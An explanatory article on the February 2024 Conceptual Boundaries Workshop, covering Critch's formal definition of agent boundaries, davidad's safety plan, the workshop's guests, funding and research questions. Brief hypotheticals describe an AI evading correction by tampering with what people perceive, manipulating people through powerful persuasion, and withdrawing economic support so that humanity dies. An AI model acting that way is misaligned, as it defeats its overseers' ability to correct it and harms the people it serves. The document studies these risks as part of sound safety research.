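# The Conceptual Boundaries Workshop for AI Safety, February 2024

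## The idea of agent boundaries in AI safety

The Conceptual Boundaries Workshop on AI safety took place on 10–12 February 2024. Chris Lakin organised it with Evan Miyazono, and thirteen people attended, according to Lakin's *Boundaries Update #1* (2024). They met to work on the proposal that the safety of a person, or of any other agent, might be specified as the preservation of the boundary between that agent and its surroundings.

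The technical meaning of "boundary" used here comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who began a series of posts about it on the forum LessWrong in July 2022. Critch's short definition, reprinted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (Lakin, 2023), is the approximate causal separation of regions in a physical or abstract space. Examples include cell membranes, skin, fences around yards, national borders and network firewalls. The definition excludes social norms that people call boundaries in everyday English, such as a colleague's request not to be telephoned after ten at night.

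Three examples recur in writing about agent boundaries, and Lakin (2023) used all of them in *Apply to the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop for AI Safety*. A bacterium has a membrane that lets nutrients in and keeps toxins out, and it dies without it. A nation stays sovereign only while nobody invades across its borders. A human mind keeps its integrity only while it can resist manipulation by filtering the information that reaches it. Because a mind has no physical surface, a boundary has to be defined in terms of influence and information, with geometry as at most a special case. Lakin (2024), in *Agent membranes and causal distance*, compared membranes to physical distance. It is hard to get shot when you are a thousand miles from everyone else, and a membrane gives some of the same protection to an agent that has to live among its threats.

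Much of the appeal of boundaries is that using them doesn't require knowing what the agent wants. Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022) presented boundaries as a concept missing from game theory and bargaining theory, which usually describe each party by a utility function, a ranking of outcomes by how much that party values them. Critch later wrote that boundaries probably "carve reality at the joints" better than preferences or utility functions do, at least for setting up a good working relationship between humanity and AI. His main argument is that an outsider can often detect a boundary by measuring how much information passes between two parts of the world, whereas preferences usually have to be inferred from behaviour. (A program with public source code is an exception, since anyone can read its preferences.) Critch also expects parties with little else in common to agree more easily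 on a concept built from information and causation than on anyone's particular tastes. He called this second argument speculative but thought it could be made into a theorem.

Respecting a bacterium's boundary means leaving its membrane alone, which does not require first working out what the bacterium prefers, as respecting its preferences would.

### Markov blankets

Critch and Lakin used the Markov blanket, a mathematical tool from the statistics of networks of variables. Suppose a listener in a windowless room decides whether to carry an umbrella after hearing a weather report on the radio. The weather and the umbrella are correlated, but the report "screens off" one from the other. Once you know the report, seeing the actual sky doesn't help you predict whether the listener will carry the umbrella, because the weather can affect that decision only through the report.

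A Markov blanket is a set of variables that does this for a whole system. Write $V$ for everything inside the system, $E$ for everything outside and $B$ for the blanket. Then $B$ is a Markov blanket if, given $B$, the inside and the outside are statistically independent:

$$P(V, E \mid B) = P(V \mid B)\,P(E \mid B)$$

In a diagram where arrows stand for causal influence, no arrow connects $E$ and $V$ directly. They influence each other only through $B$, just as most of what happens to your body has to come through your skin.

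Real boundaries leak some information, so a yes-or-no test of independence is not much use. Conditional mutual information measures how much they leak. It is the number of bits by which learning one variable reduces your uncertainty about another, given what you already know, and it is zero exactly when the two are conditionally independent.

### Critch's definition

Critch published a formal definition in October 2022 that adds time and a distinction between inward and outward influence to the plain Markov blanket. In this definition, the world moves through a series of states, each depending only on the one before. Critch divides every state into four parts, without gaps or overlap: the viscera (the inside), the active boundary, the passive boundary, and the environment. The viscera mostly control the active boundary, which amounts to the system's actions, and the environment mostly controls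 the passive boundary, which amounts to its perceptions. The parts are features of the world and need not be separate regions of space.

| Part | In a person, roughly | What it may directly affect one step later |
|---|---|---|
| Viscera ($V$) | thoughts, internal organs | viscera, active boundary |
| Active boundary ($A$) | speech, movement | all four parts |
| Passive boundary ($P$) | what eyes, ears and skin register | all four parts |
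| Environment ($E$) | everything else | passive boundary, environment |

The content of the definition lies in the influences that the table leaves out. The environment may not act directly on the viscera or on the system's actions, and the viscera may not act directly on the environment or on the system's perceptions. Critch measures how badly a real system breaks these two rules with two quantities, infiltration and exfiltration:

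$$\mathrm{Infil}(\phi) := \mathrm{Agg}_{t\ge 0}\;\mathrm{Mut}_{W^\omega\sim\phi}\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t \mid (V_t,A_t,P_t)\big)$$

$$\mathrm{Exfil}(\phi) := \mathrm{Agg}_{t\ge 0}\;\mathrm{Mut}_{W^\omega\sim\phi}\big((P_{t+1},E_{t+1});\,V_t \mid (A_t,P_t,E_t)\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is a probability distribution over whole histories of the world, $\mathrm{Mut}$ is conditional mutual information, and $\mathrm{Agg}$ is a way of combining the time steps, such as an average or a maximum. Infiltration measures how many more bits about the agent's next thoughts and actions an observer would gain by looking at the environment, if the observer already knew the agent's entire present state, including its perceptions. Exfiltration measures how much reading the agent's mind would help an observer predict what happens outside it next, if the observer already knew everything outside it. Lakin connects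 exfiltration with privacy. The separation is perfect when both measures are zero. Critch asks only for something close to that, so he calls a boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket".

A coin toss shows how the first quantity behaves. Let $E_t$ be a fair coin, independent of the agent's present state $(V_t, A_t, P_t)$, and suppose the agent's next action carries no information about the coin beyond that in its next internal state. An observer who knows the agent's present state still has 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin.

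- If the agent's next internal state $V_{t+1}$ copies the coin directly, then seeing $V_{t+1}$ removes all of that uncertainty, and infiltration is 1 bit.
- If the copy is right 90% of the time, the uncertainty left over is $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$ bits, and infiltration is about 0.53 bits.
- If the coin has no direct effect on the agent, infiltration is 0.

If the agent instead looks at the coin, the result reaches the passive boundary at one step and the agent's thoughts at the next. Infiltration stays at zero throughout because the formula treats the agent's perceptions as already known. The agent ends up with the same bit of knowledge as in the first case, but Critch's quantity tracks only the route the information took.

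Critch left the choice of $\mathrm{Agg}$ open, but anyone who wants to use infiltration as a safety criterion would have to settle it, because different aggregations can give very different results. If a 1-bit leak happens at one step in ten, the average is 0.1 bits and the maximum is 1 bit. One stabbing in a long life would nearly vanish in an average. Bits also don't measure damage, since whether a bullet has entered someone's skull is at most one bit of information.

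Critch also describes a living system by a decision rule, which takes the system's present viscera, actions and perceptions and returns probabilities for its next viscera and actions. Because the rule ignores the environment, it can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. Critch defines a living system as one whose decisions tend to keep such a rule true of it. The rule only has to predict what the system does, so it need not be wise.

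This last part helps with a puzzle from the comments on one of Lakin's later posts. Cells generally let viruses in through the membrane, just as they let in nutrients, so it is unclear why an infection is a violation and a meal is not, if the explanation cannot appeal to what the cell prefers. Critch's definition suggests that an infection is a violation because the virus goes on to wreck the process by which the cell was running itself, which the nutrient does not do. That seems right as far as it goes, but it makes the judgment depend on what happens after the crossing, so counting the bits that cross the membrane will not be enough.

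After finishing a second draft, Critch came across a 2022 book by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Karl Friston on active inference, Friston's theory of how living things perceive and act, and found a four-part diagram nearly identical to his own. The book treats organisms as minimising surprise inside their Markov blankets, but Critch thinks that many settle for good enough, and that they are around to be studied because they tend to keep themselves going as decision-makers. By the time the workshop met, people were also debating whether a Markov blanket can follow an agent that moves about, and whether the definition should rest on a physical clock at all.

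### Why davidad wanted boundaries

David Dalrymple, who goes by davidad, had a specific job for the concept. davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022), sketched a plan for using very capable AI without having to trust it. People and AI tools would build a formal model of the world that humans can understand. Separately, they would write down in the model's language what must and must not happen. Other AI systems would then search for plans, and a verification algorithm would check each plan against the model and the criteria before anyone put it into effect. (By March 2024 davidad regarded this draft as largely outdated by Safeguarded AI, the research programme that grew out of it.)

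A checker of this kind needs mathematical criteria, and nobody knows how to write down human values mathematically. Davidad's way around this is the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis, which supposes that there are human-understandable features of how the world might unfold, each scored at zero (no violation) or below, such that keeping all the scores near zero is feasible and makes existential safety very likely. A complete theory of what humanity would endorse on reflection would be more than enough, and Davidad hoped to find a formal property somewhere in the large gap between that and the minimal demand "don't kill everyone". His optimism came in large part from recent work on boundaries by Critch and Scott Garrabrant.

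His own analogy is that you can know nothing about music and still be confident that your ears are safe, as long as the sound stays below 80 decibels.

In January 2023 davidad named "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings" as his favourite target for a first powerful AI. He thought it much less ambitious than "human values" and less unnatural than corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from one's makers. He also sketched how a guardian system might score its own performance by how the worst-off citizen fares, counting both violations of that citizen's boundary and any shortfall in basic resources. Because the score is a minimum rather than a sum, the system cannot make up for violating one person's boundary by protecting a million others.

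*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), which davidad proofread, shows how little a rule against crossing boundaries would cover. The rule would cover violence and pandemics, because a knife or a pathogen comes from outside. It would probably not cover cancer, which arises inside the Markov blanket, and an AI that went in to cure it would itself cross the boundary. The rule is clearly inadequate as a complete morality, but davidad wanted it for a narrower purpose, to get humanity through a dangerous period with its options open. For that purpose, leaving cancer to human doctors is acceptable.

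### Lakin's posts before the workshop

These ideas were scattered across posts, comments and tweets until Lakin compiled them in May 2023. The compilation shows that people wanted to use the word "boundaries" for many different purposes. Alongside Critch's and davidad's ideas, it included Mark Miller's work in computer security, where each process gets access only to the resources it needs and cryptography can enforce the limits. John Wentworth, who studies how agents work, contributed a list of open questions, including why biological systems are so modular and whether trained neural networks are too.

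An early and rather good objection to the compilation was that an AI could automate the whole economy, wait until people had forgotten how to run it, and then stop maintaining it. Everyone would die, even though the AI had crossed no boundary. Lakin replied that if the AI had promised its support, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft, and therefore a violation. That may be right, but it extends the concept far beyond cell membranes and doesn't cover an AI that never promised anything.

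Lakin came to prefer the word "membrane", which Critch had suggested as an alternative in his first post. *“Membranes” is better terminology than “boundaries” alone* (2023) gives the practical reason that listeners kept hearing "boundaries" in the everyday sense, which partly conflicts with the technical one. Lakin also preferred "membrane" because a membrane is a living thing that maintains itself against disturbance, unlike a line on a map.

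Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, published on 3 January 2024, five weeks before the workshop, is the post that states the case for safety most directly. Its three examples all have the form "survives only if", which makes an intact membrane a necessary condition of safety. Lakin then suggests that membranes might "largely" formalise safety, though they do not capture all of it. In one line, Lakin goes further and writes that you don't die if your physical boundary isn't violated. Taken literally, that is false, because people can die of cancer or starvation without such a violation.

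When a reader raised a list of awkward cases, davidad answered each one. He took piercing a boundary to mean making the simplified causal model in which that boundary exists predict worse than it otherwise would have. Ordinary speech is not piercing, even when it distracts you, because the model already includes hearing as a channel. Entombing someone in their house in concrete probably is, because people can normally walk out into the street. Withholding a cure from a dying person is not piercing, and destroying all of someone's food without touching them almost surely is not either. Davidad concluded that, besides the prohibitions, an AI would need a handful of positive goals, such as supplying clean water and food and keeping the air breathable. He was least comfortable about advertising. He thought persuasion of unprecedented power would violate a boundary but ordinary advertising might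 not, and he called this a weak point of the concept.

Another commenter doubted that any precise definition of a membrane could be useful and also come close to guaranteeing safety. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and davidad, 2024), a dialogue from 6 February, though, Lakin described the January post as arguing for a necessary condition, and the two agreed that protecting boundaries would not be sufficient for safety.

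## The call for applications, the guests and the money

Lakin posted the call for applications on LessWrong on 27 November 2023, about eleven weeks before the meeting, and announced a workshop in Austin, Texas. Lakin's update of April 2024 gives the dates and the full guest list but no location. Miyazono (2024), in *Atlas Computing updates*, mentioned the workshop sixteen days after it ended, also without a location. Neither account mentions a change of plan, so the group probably met in Austin.

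### Two versions of the call

Lakin rewrote the call within weeks of posting it, and the revised version replaced the first on LessWrong under the original date. The first version survives because The Nonlinear Library, a text-to-speech podcast of forum posts, had already recorded it. Lakin apparently kept editing after applications closed, since the revised text links to the post on formalising safety published on 3 January.

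In the first version of the call, Lakin described a small workshop for which six people had confirmed: davidad, Critch, Scott Garrabrant, TJ (Tushant Jha) and the two organisers. Lakin wanted six to ten more people with either of two qualifications. The first was experience with a theory that separates agents from their environment. Lakin's examples were active inference, embedded agency (the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about) and gap junctions (channels that pass small molecules and electrical signals directly between neighbouring cells). Gap junctions complicate a theory of boundaries because the cells they join share part of their insides, which makes it less clear where one agent stops and the next begins.

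The other qualification was being willing and able to carry out the projects planned at the workshop. Lakin suggested PhD candidates and postdocs looking for something new to work on. Lakin wrote that the worst outcome of a workshop is "a bunch of promised follow-ups that result in nothing". Lakin also asked for help advertising outside LessWrong, so as not to hear only from its readers.

By the time of the revised call, eight people had confirmed. The two additions were Alex Zhu and Allison Duettmann, who directs the Intelligent Cooperation programme at the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports research on emerging technologies. Lakin set a deadline of 22 December and now wanted only four to six more people, which lowered the maximum size from sixteen to fourteen.

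Formal computer security moved to the top of the list of useful backgrounds, and Lakin added a passage on protecting critical infrastructure with cryptographic limits on access, an approach already in the compilation. Lakin thought something similar might be possible for physical property but did not explain how.

Lakin also added five discussion questions and said the workshop was intended to identify promising research directions and empirical projects, both for formalising boundaries and for applying them to safety. Lakin gave the rather ambitious example of working out what it would take to specify a formal language for an ethics based on boundaries. The revised call no longer included the request for people able to carry out projects or the warning about follow-ups. Someone who read only this version could have expected three days of theory, although one of the five questions was which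 empirical projects could help soonest.

Lakin also changed the argument for boundaries. In the first version, Lakin wrote that an agent maintains its autonomy when others respect its boundary, which makes that respect sufficient for autonomy. In the revised version, as in the January post, Lakin claimed only that an intact boundary is necessary for autonomy, which is much easier to defend.

### Chefs and cooks

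Lakin returned to the problem of empty follow-ups on Manifund, a website where people raise money for charitable projects, and this time included a budget. Lakin (2023) proposed dividing the work between "chefs" and "cooks". The chefs were people who had already thought a lot about boundaries, such as davidad, Critch and Garrabrant. At the workshop, they would choose research directions and think up empirical projects. The organisers would then give the projects to cooks, who had the skill and time to carry them out.

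A seed fund would pay the cooks to begin work at once. Lakin tentatively estimated that it would need $40,000, enough to pay four cooks $10,000 each for one month. The workshop itself was already fully funded. A researcher who leaves a workshop with a good idea usually has to find a funder and wait for an answer, and meanwhile goes back to work that already pays. Lakin hoped that money raised in advance would let people change their research agendas immediately. A month is too short to finish much research, so the payments make most sense as a bridge to a larger grant.

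In a separate application for the seed fund, Lakin asked for the same $40,000. Lakin answered the question about the probability of success without giving a number, but promised to return the money if the workshop produced no projects worth funding.

In December Lakin reported many great applications from potential cooks, and far more interested people than the workshop had room for. Then, on 13 January 2024, Lakin added a note that the people invited "all seem to have research funding anyway". Lakin was now most interested in paying for a second workshop, which davidad had asked for, and sought up to $93,392 for it, though probably nearer $75,000. (The $40,000 came through all the same. Lakin announced on 9 February, the day before the workshop opened, that the blogger Scott Alexander's ACX Grants programme had awarded it.)

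The seed fund was based on the assumption that lack of money would stop people from pursuing the workshop's ideas. That wouldn't be true of guests who already had grants or salaries. But Lakin also described a cook as needing free time, and a researcher with a funded agenda may well have less of that than a postdoc between projects. The January note therefore removes the reason to pay the guests, but it doesn't show that any of them could start on something new. Lakin didn't report what happened to the would-be cooks who had applied, but few places were left, so most of them presumably didn't get one.

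### The guests

Thirteen people came, all eight from the revised call and five others, which was within the range Lakin had asked for. Lakin published their names without affiliations. Most of the affiliations are easy to find from the guests' other work, but Zhu's and Adam Goldstein's are harder. Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend USA 2025* (2025) lists Goldstein with the company Softmax, but it dates from almost two years after the workshop.

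| Guest | First listed in | What they brought |
|---|---|---|
| David "davidad" Dalrymple | first call | a plan for safe AI that needs formal safety criteria |
| Andrew Critch | first call | the formal definition of a boundary |
| Scott Garrabrant | first call | Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of dividing a world into agent and environment |
| TJ (Tushant Jha) | first call | a separate set of ideas about boundaries |
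| Chris Lakin | first call | the compilation of earlier writing, and the idea for the workshop |
| Evan Miyazono | first call | experience in running research programmes |
| Allison Duettmann | revised call | work on cooperation between humans and AI, and a tie to a backer |
| Alex Zhu | revised call | not stated |
| Jeff Beck | attendance list | computational neuroscience and active inference |
| Manuel Baltieri | attendance list | mathematical work on active inference and artificial life |
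| Abram Demski | attendance list | embedded agency, and doubts about Markov blankets |
| Lisa Thiergart | attendance list | AI safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| Adam Goldstein | attendance list | not stated |

Both organisers had a background in physics. Miyazono earned a doctorate in applied physics at Caltech, then spent six years leading metascience (the study of how research works and how to improve it) and special projects at the technology company Protocol Labs, where his team included davidad. According to Lakin, Miyazono had just started Atlas Computing as the organisation for davidad's Open Agency Architecture, so the workshop was closely tied to that plan from the beginning. Lakin had been at Carnegie Mellon, had run operations for a retreat for the winners of an AI alignment contest, and was doing independent research on boundaries with money from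 a private donor.

The first people to confirm wanted different things from boundaries. In the dialogue published four days before the meeting, Lakin said Garrabrant was interested in using boundaries to keep causes local and the world predictable, which is quite different from protecting the boundaries of agents in particular. Davidad wanted to formalise prohibitions on harm, on disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, on excluding humans from cooperation.

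Lakin had not yet spoken to Critch and relied on davidad's earlier remark that Critch hoped to find a "boundary protocol", a rule for when crossing a boundary is allowed, that would let anyone who followed it cooperate safely with other agents. Lakin couldn't summarise Jha's ideas at all. Davidad thought it risky to try, because the ideas have many nuances that are easy to get wrong, and suggested inviting Jha into the conversation.

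Demski disagreed more directly. According to the call, Markov blankets could formalise the boundaries in question. On 20 November 2023, a week before the call went up, Demski had posted *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, whose full title makes an exception for blankets that are "non-causal". Lakin knew of the post, because Lakin maintains LessWrong's topic page *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]* under the username Chipmonk (2023), and the page lists the post beside Critch's series. Inviting Demski, who had just disputed the call's claim about Markov blankets, was a good decision for a workshop on concepts.

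The newcomers covered active inference and embedded agency best among the fields Lakin had advertised for. Demski and Garrabrant had written *Embedded Agency*, which gave the second field its name. Lakin was less successful in attracting people from outside LessWrong. Critch, davidad, Demski, Garrabrant and Lakin had all posted there.

### Who paid for the workshop

Lakin credited three backers: the Foresight Institute, Blake Borgeson, who co-founded the drug-discovery company Recursion, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks to humanity's future. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5,000 and, according to Lakin, let the organisers put the money towards the seed fund instead if they preferred. Lakin did not say how much the other two backers gave or what the workshop cost in total.

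Foresight had its own interest in boundaries. Foresight Institute's *Working Group 3*, an undated summary from a different workshop, describes a group that tried to define boundaries in a way people could understand and machines could act on. The group considered using Markov blankets to find boundaries from correlations, and describing boundaries in terms that would help people respect them. It looked at applications in software, video games, computer security and biology. Its scope was broader than Critch's because it included emotional and psychological boundaries, some of which are close to the everyday sense of the word that his definition leaves out.

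Austin Chen, who helps run Manifund, gave $1,000 through the site and explained why in a comment on Lakin's proposal. Chen had watched Lakin lecture the week before at Vision Weekend, Foresight's annual festival, and found it "an interesting and novel way to think about agents". Chen wrote that the work was at a very early stage but had a chance of helping people understand coordination among AIs, humans and organisations. Chen had also met Miyazono there and liked his track record and energy.

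Chen added that Lakin was a friend, and that this "cuts both ways". The friendship was a reason to trust Lakin as a person, but the conflict of interest was a reason not to fund much of the project. This is a mild endorsement of the research, and Chen had reason to be generous, though Chen did disclose the friendship alongside the funding.

Lakin's *Conceptual Boundaries Workshop @ Vision Weekend US 2024* (2024), a recording on Foresight's website, is almost certainly a talk about the workshop, not film of the February meeting or evidence of a second one. Lakin is the only speaker, and Foresight lists the recording among other single-speaker talks, such as Adam Gleave's on the robustness of AI systems. Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend USA 2024* (2024) also names Lakin and Miyazono among that year's presenters. The talk is probably not the lecture that Chen had seen at the 2023 festival,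 though Foresight gives neither a date nor an abstract for the recording.

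## The questions put to the workshop

The revised call set the workshop five questions. Lakin asked:

- how boundaries can help with safety;
- how to define a "boundary protocol", the rule for permitted crossings, formally;
- how to generalise Critch's definition, which depends on physical time, to logical time;
- which fields already have theories and working examples of such boundaries;
- which empirical projects could soonest help people build and check safety methods based on boundaries.

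Several guests had already taken positions on these questions in posts and comments, and davidad explained his in response to Lakin's questions in their dialogue of 6 February. Any of them may have changed their minds during the three-day workshop.

### What boundaries could do for safety

Critch had the broadest ambitions. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* lists eight open problems in AI alignment that he thought would benefit from a better account of a living system's boundary. They include keeping an AI confined to a box, limiting its side effects, stopping it from optimising harder than its task requires, and making it corrigible. An AI might avoid correction by tampering with what people see or think, and in a later post Critch described corrigibility partly as respect for the boundary around a person's ability to decide whether to correct the system.

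Davidad based his division of prohibitions into harm, disrespect for autonomy and exclusion from cooperation on the philosopher Garrett Cullity's *Concern, Respect, and Cooperation*. Lakin could see how boundaries would help to prevent harm and disrespect, but not how they would help to prevent exclusion, and asked for an example. Davidad replied that an AI might model people's insides so well that it came to see them as computer-controlled characters in a video game. Its designers could use boundaries to identify the humans in the world, then define a cooperative game in which each of them counts as a player.

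He admitted he hadn't thought much about this, and his plan for safe AI doesn't depend on it. In August 2023 he had written that humans could not be full parties to an agreement about values between superintelligences. He proposed keeping the AI in a box and taking from it only plans for limited tasks that verifiably respect human boundaries. He thought this could work even if no AI ever valued humans for their own sake.

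Davidad thought boundaries might also help with the formal world-model in his plan. Engineers often model a fluid by dividing it into cells and tracking the flow across each cell's edges. If an AI's world-model similarly treated things with boundaries as basic, people would be more likely to appear in it as distinct things. The alternative was to build a neutral model of causes, with human help, and mark the boundaries on it afterwards. He hadn't decided which was better.

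A commenter on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* objected that an AI could let everyone die by withdrawing its support. The commenter still thought boundaries were an important concept for ethics, but doubted that any finite set of rules could guarantee humanity's survival. Conversely, the commenter argued, killing Hitler in 1940 would have been right even though it crossed a boundary.

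Lakin supported the reply about broken promises with an analogy. When Alice makes Bob a promise, she gives him a piece of herself, and he plans his future around it. If she takes it back on terms they never agreed to, she steals from him. Lakin was less sure about the question about Hitler. The theory might have to minimise the net number of violations, but that brought it uncomfortably close to utilitarianism, which Lakin disliked.

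The reply about promises is hard to express in Critch's terms, because an AI that stops delivering food doesn't get around anyone's boundary, so infiltration doesn't rise. But under the second half of his definition, a living system's survival also requires its surroundings to stay hospitable enough for it to keep running itself. Critch suggested this as a definition of having a niche. An AI that withdraws its support destroys humanity's niche whether or not it ever promised anything. This covers the case that Lakin's reply leaves open, but it requires a duty to keep the world liveable as well as a ban on crossing boundaries. Davidad had already accepted something like that duty when he added food, water and air to his list of goals.

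### Permission to cross

Davidad usually uses surgery to show why boundaries need protocols. A patient agrees to let a surgeon cut through their skin to remove a tumour. A guardian AI whose only rule is that blades must not pierce skin will stop the operation, and neither the patient nor the surgeon can prevent this.

davidad thought that Critch's full vision of boundary protocols, if it worked out, would be "strictly superior" to his own plan for boundaries, but said he didn't see how to fill in the mathematical details. Since Critch had supplied the mathematics of plain boundaries, davidad hoped that Critch, perhaps with help from others at the workshop, could write down at least some indications of how to formalise protocols.

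Critch had made a start with the example of two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Alex opens up while leaving Bailey's decision rule running, and Bailey then opens up by following that rule, the DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. Critch guessed that colonies of living things tend to develop standard protocols of this kind. He also pointed to the Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics, as a protocol that humans have already written for a powerful non-human institution, science. Under the report, scientists must respect the autonomy of the people they experiment on.

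The example of Alex and Bailey leaves out deception. Critch's decision rule only has to predict what a system does, so a patient whom an AI has talked into a pointless operation also consents in line with their decision rule. A protocol would therefore have to check how consent came about and rule out consent obtained through an earlier violation. This raises the problem of persuasion again, which davidad already considered a weak point of the concept. Lakin had noted under the compilation that consent doesn't always cancel a violation, but gave no rule for telling when it does.

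Miyazono raised a different problem in a comment on Lakin's dialogue with davidad, which is that people sometimes have to choose between reasonable places to draw a boundary. He thought boundaries could formalise property rights or the sovereignty of a town, but culture, law and custom set those limits, which vary wildly. He saw an advantage in this, since developers could build systems to match the boundaries that the law already protects instead of deriving the right ones from first principles and then persuading everyone to adopt them.

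Miyazono guessed that naturally occurring boundaries might be enough for preserving life, and that other participants might consider the rest out of scope. But his own hard cases are mostly about life and bodies:

- When does a fetus or baby get its own boundary?
- If a bodily boundary rests on the continuation of metabolism, is euthanasia always a violation?
- What toxins can you feed someone, and how much, before you violate their boundary? Everyone breathes out carbon dioxide near other people, and a little alcohol is different from a lot.

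A protocol for consent might settle some cases of euthanasia, but not the question about the fetus, who cannot consent and may or may not be a separate party. The toxins are hard to handle with a measure based on information, because a glass of wine and a fatal dose differ in their chemistry, and someone has to choose the threshold. Critch hoped that strangers with little in common could agree on boundaries because boundaries are measurable. Miyazono's cases suggest that the strangers would still need to negotiate to some extent.

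### From physical time to logical time

Critch's definition compares the state of the whole world at one tick of a clock with its state at the next. He knew this ignored relativity, in which observers can disagree about the order of distant events, but he didn't think that made his concept useless. Davidad called a single global clock "clearly inadequate".

The length of the tick is a problem even without relativity. Suppose a ball is flying towards you and the clock ticks once a second. At one tick the ball is too far away for you to notice, and by the next you have seen it and decided to duck. The outside world has changed your thoughts within a single tick, so the formula counts ordinary eyesight as infiltration. Much shorter ticks would fix this, since the light would reach your eyes at one tick and affect your thoughts at a later one. Critch wrote that he could add a parameter for tick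 length in future work but doubted that it was crucial, though it probably is for a safety criterion.

Davidad preferred a partial order of causes, in which one event comes before another only if the first can influence the second. Events that cannot influence each other have no order. For example, a ball moves toward you, then light from it reaches your eye, and then you decide to duck. You can describe this order without specifying what someone on the other side of the world was doing at the time. Davidad thought a partial order might be enough for his purposes.

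As davidad understood it, Garrabrant wanted to remove time from the definition of boundaries. The reasons go back to MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021), in which Garrabrant discusses Newcomb's problem. In this problem, a very accurate predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box alone and leave a second, smaller prize behind. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty by the time you choose, but the contents depend on your choice. Your decision therefore in some sense comes first in logical time, which orders events by what depends on what.

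Ordering events this way can produce loops. If two programs can read each other's code, each may cooperate because it can prove that the other will, so each one's cooperation seems to cause the other's. Garrabrant hoped to resolve these loops with abstraction. An abstract version of your choice comes before the predictor fills the box, and the detailed physical choice comes after. Likewise, an abstract proof of cooperation comes before either program runs.

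Judea Pearl's standard mathematics of causation doesn't handle this well. You calculate an abstract description from the detailed one, so the natural arrow runs from the detailed version to the abstract version, but Garrabrant needs it to run the other way. If you reverse the arrow, you can also add a second copy of the abstract version after the detailed one, and the mathematics gives you no way to tell which copy is earlier.

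Garrabrant wrote *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022) because some things worth drawing boundaries around have no definite place in space. Examples include genes, memes, algorithms and a person whom the environment is predicting. Garrabrant expected such "informational organisms" to become more and more powerful relative to physical ones.

Critch's measure of privacy also fails to capture prediction. Suppose an AI builds an exact copy of your mind after years of listening to you talk. Speech is one of your actions, so no information bypasses your boundary while the AI listens. The copy is then part of the environment, so an observer who already knows everything outside you would learn nothing more by reading your mind. Exfiltration is zero, but the AI can predict what you will say. Lakin made a related point in the dialogue, saying that if you could simulate someone from a detailed brain scan, they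 would no longer be sovereign from your perspective, and "the boundaries abstraction falls apart". An ordering by logical dependence would at least reflect that the AI's prediction depends on the same computation as your decision.

Davidad considered Garrabrant's view of time better than his own partial order, and said he wouldn't be shocked if it turned out to be necessary. But he thought it would make boundaries even harder to define. Garrabrant wrote that saying something interesting about boundaries with a simple notion of time is better than saying nothing.

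### Theories that already existed

Lakin's call listed several sources of existing theories, including active inference, Michael Levin's work on how cells cooperate, Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and the object-capability model from computer security. Of these fields, computer security has the most practical results. Lakin compared an agent's boundary to permissions on a computer, since only you can observe your own experience, like having permission to read a file, and only you can control your actions, like having permission to write to it. But programmers set the limits of a process, while an AI would have to find the boundary of a person or a bacterium. Lakin relied on Markov blankets for this, and two of the guests had published arguments against using them this way.

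Demski makes an argument about agents that move, and credits it to Sam Eisenstat. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, Lakin's summary of a conversation with Demski, illustrates the argument with a grasshopper that may hop left or right, depending on what it senses. In a model of the world whose variables describe small regions of space at particular moments, a Markov blanket is a fixed set of those variables. If the blanket includes both landing spots, it will always include some empty air. If it includes neither, it will lose the grasshopper when it jumps, and if it includes only one, that will sometimes be the wrong one.

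Waiting to see which way the grasshopper hops doesn't help. *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* explains that a Markov blanket is a property of the probabilities in the whole model, before anyone learns the outcome. (Once you know the value of every variable, there is nothing more to learn, so any set would count as a blanket.) You could instead build a model with a variable that follows the grasshopper wherever it goes, but then you have already specified where the agent is and don't need a blanket to find it.

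John Wentworth replied that this notion of a blanket was too narrow, because any quantity that screens off the inside from the outside can be a blanket, not only a set of the model's original variables. For example, you can define "the temperature at the surface of the skin" without knowing where the skin will be. Demski, posting as abramdemski (2023), accepted this and marked the argument "no longer endorsed" in the title, then later replaced that label with the exception for non-causal blankets.

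The new label is a real qualification, because a quantity that moves with the skin no longer corresponds to fixed points in a causal diagram, and Critch needs causes to tell an agent's inputs from its outputs. One commenter suggested building a second, simpler causal model on top of the physical one, with a map between them under which interventions in one match interventions in the other. That could restore the distinction between inputs and outputs, but someone would still have to find the right map. Lakin mentioned that three other alignment researchers didn't follow Demski's original criticism or disagreed with it a lot. Even so, the exchange left a serious gap in the call's claim that Markov blankets can formalise boundaries. Demski saw no fundamental reason why a suitable definition couldn't exist, and wanted to find one.

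Baltieri's objection would apply even to an agent that never moved. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga et al., 2022), a peer-reviewed article Baltieri co-authored, distinguishes two things called Markov blankets. "Pearl blankets" are a tool for reasoning with a model, while "Friston blankets" are supposed to be the real edges of organisms.

One of the article's examples shows how much a Markov blanket can differ from a physical boundary. A burglar or the neighbour's cat may cause movement in a house, which sets off an alarm. A power surge can also set off the alarm. The Markov blanket of the movement consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge is included because, once you know the alarm has gone off, learning that there was no surge makes movement more likely. These four things are what you would want to know to guess whether anything moved,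 but they are not the movement's physical edge.

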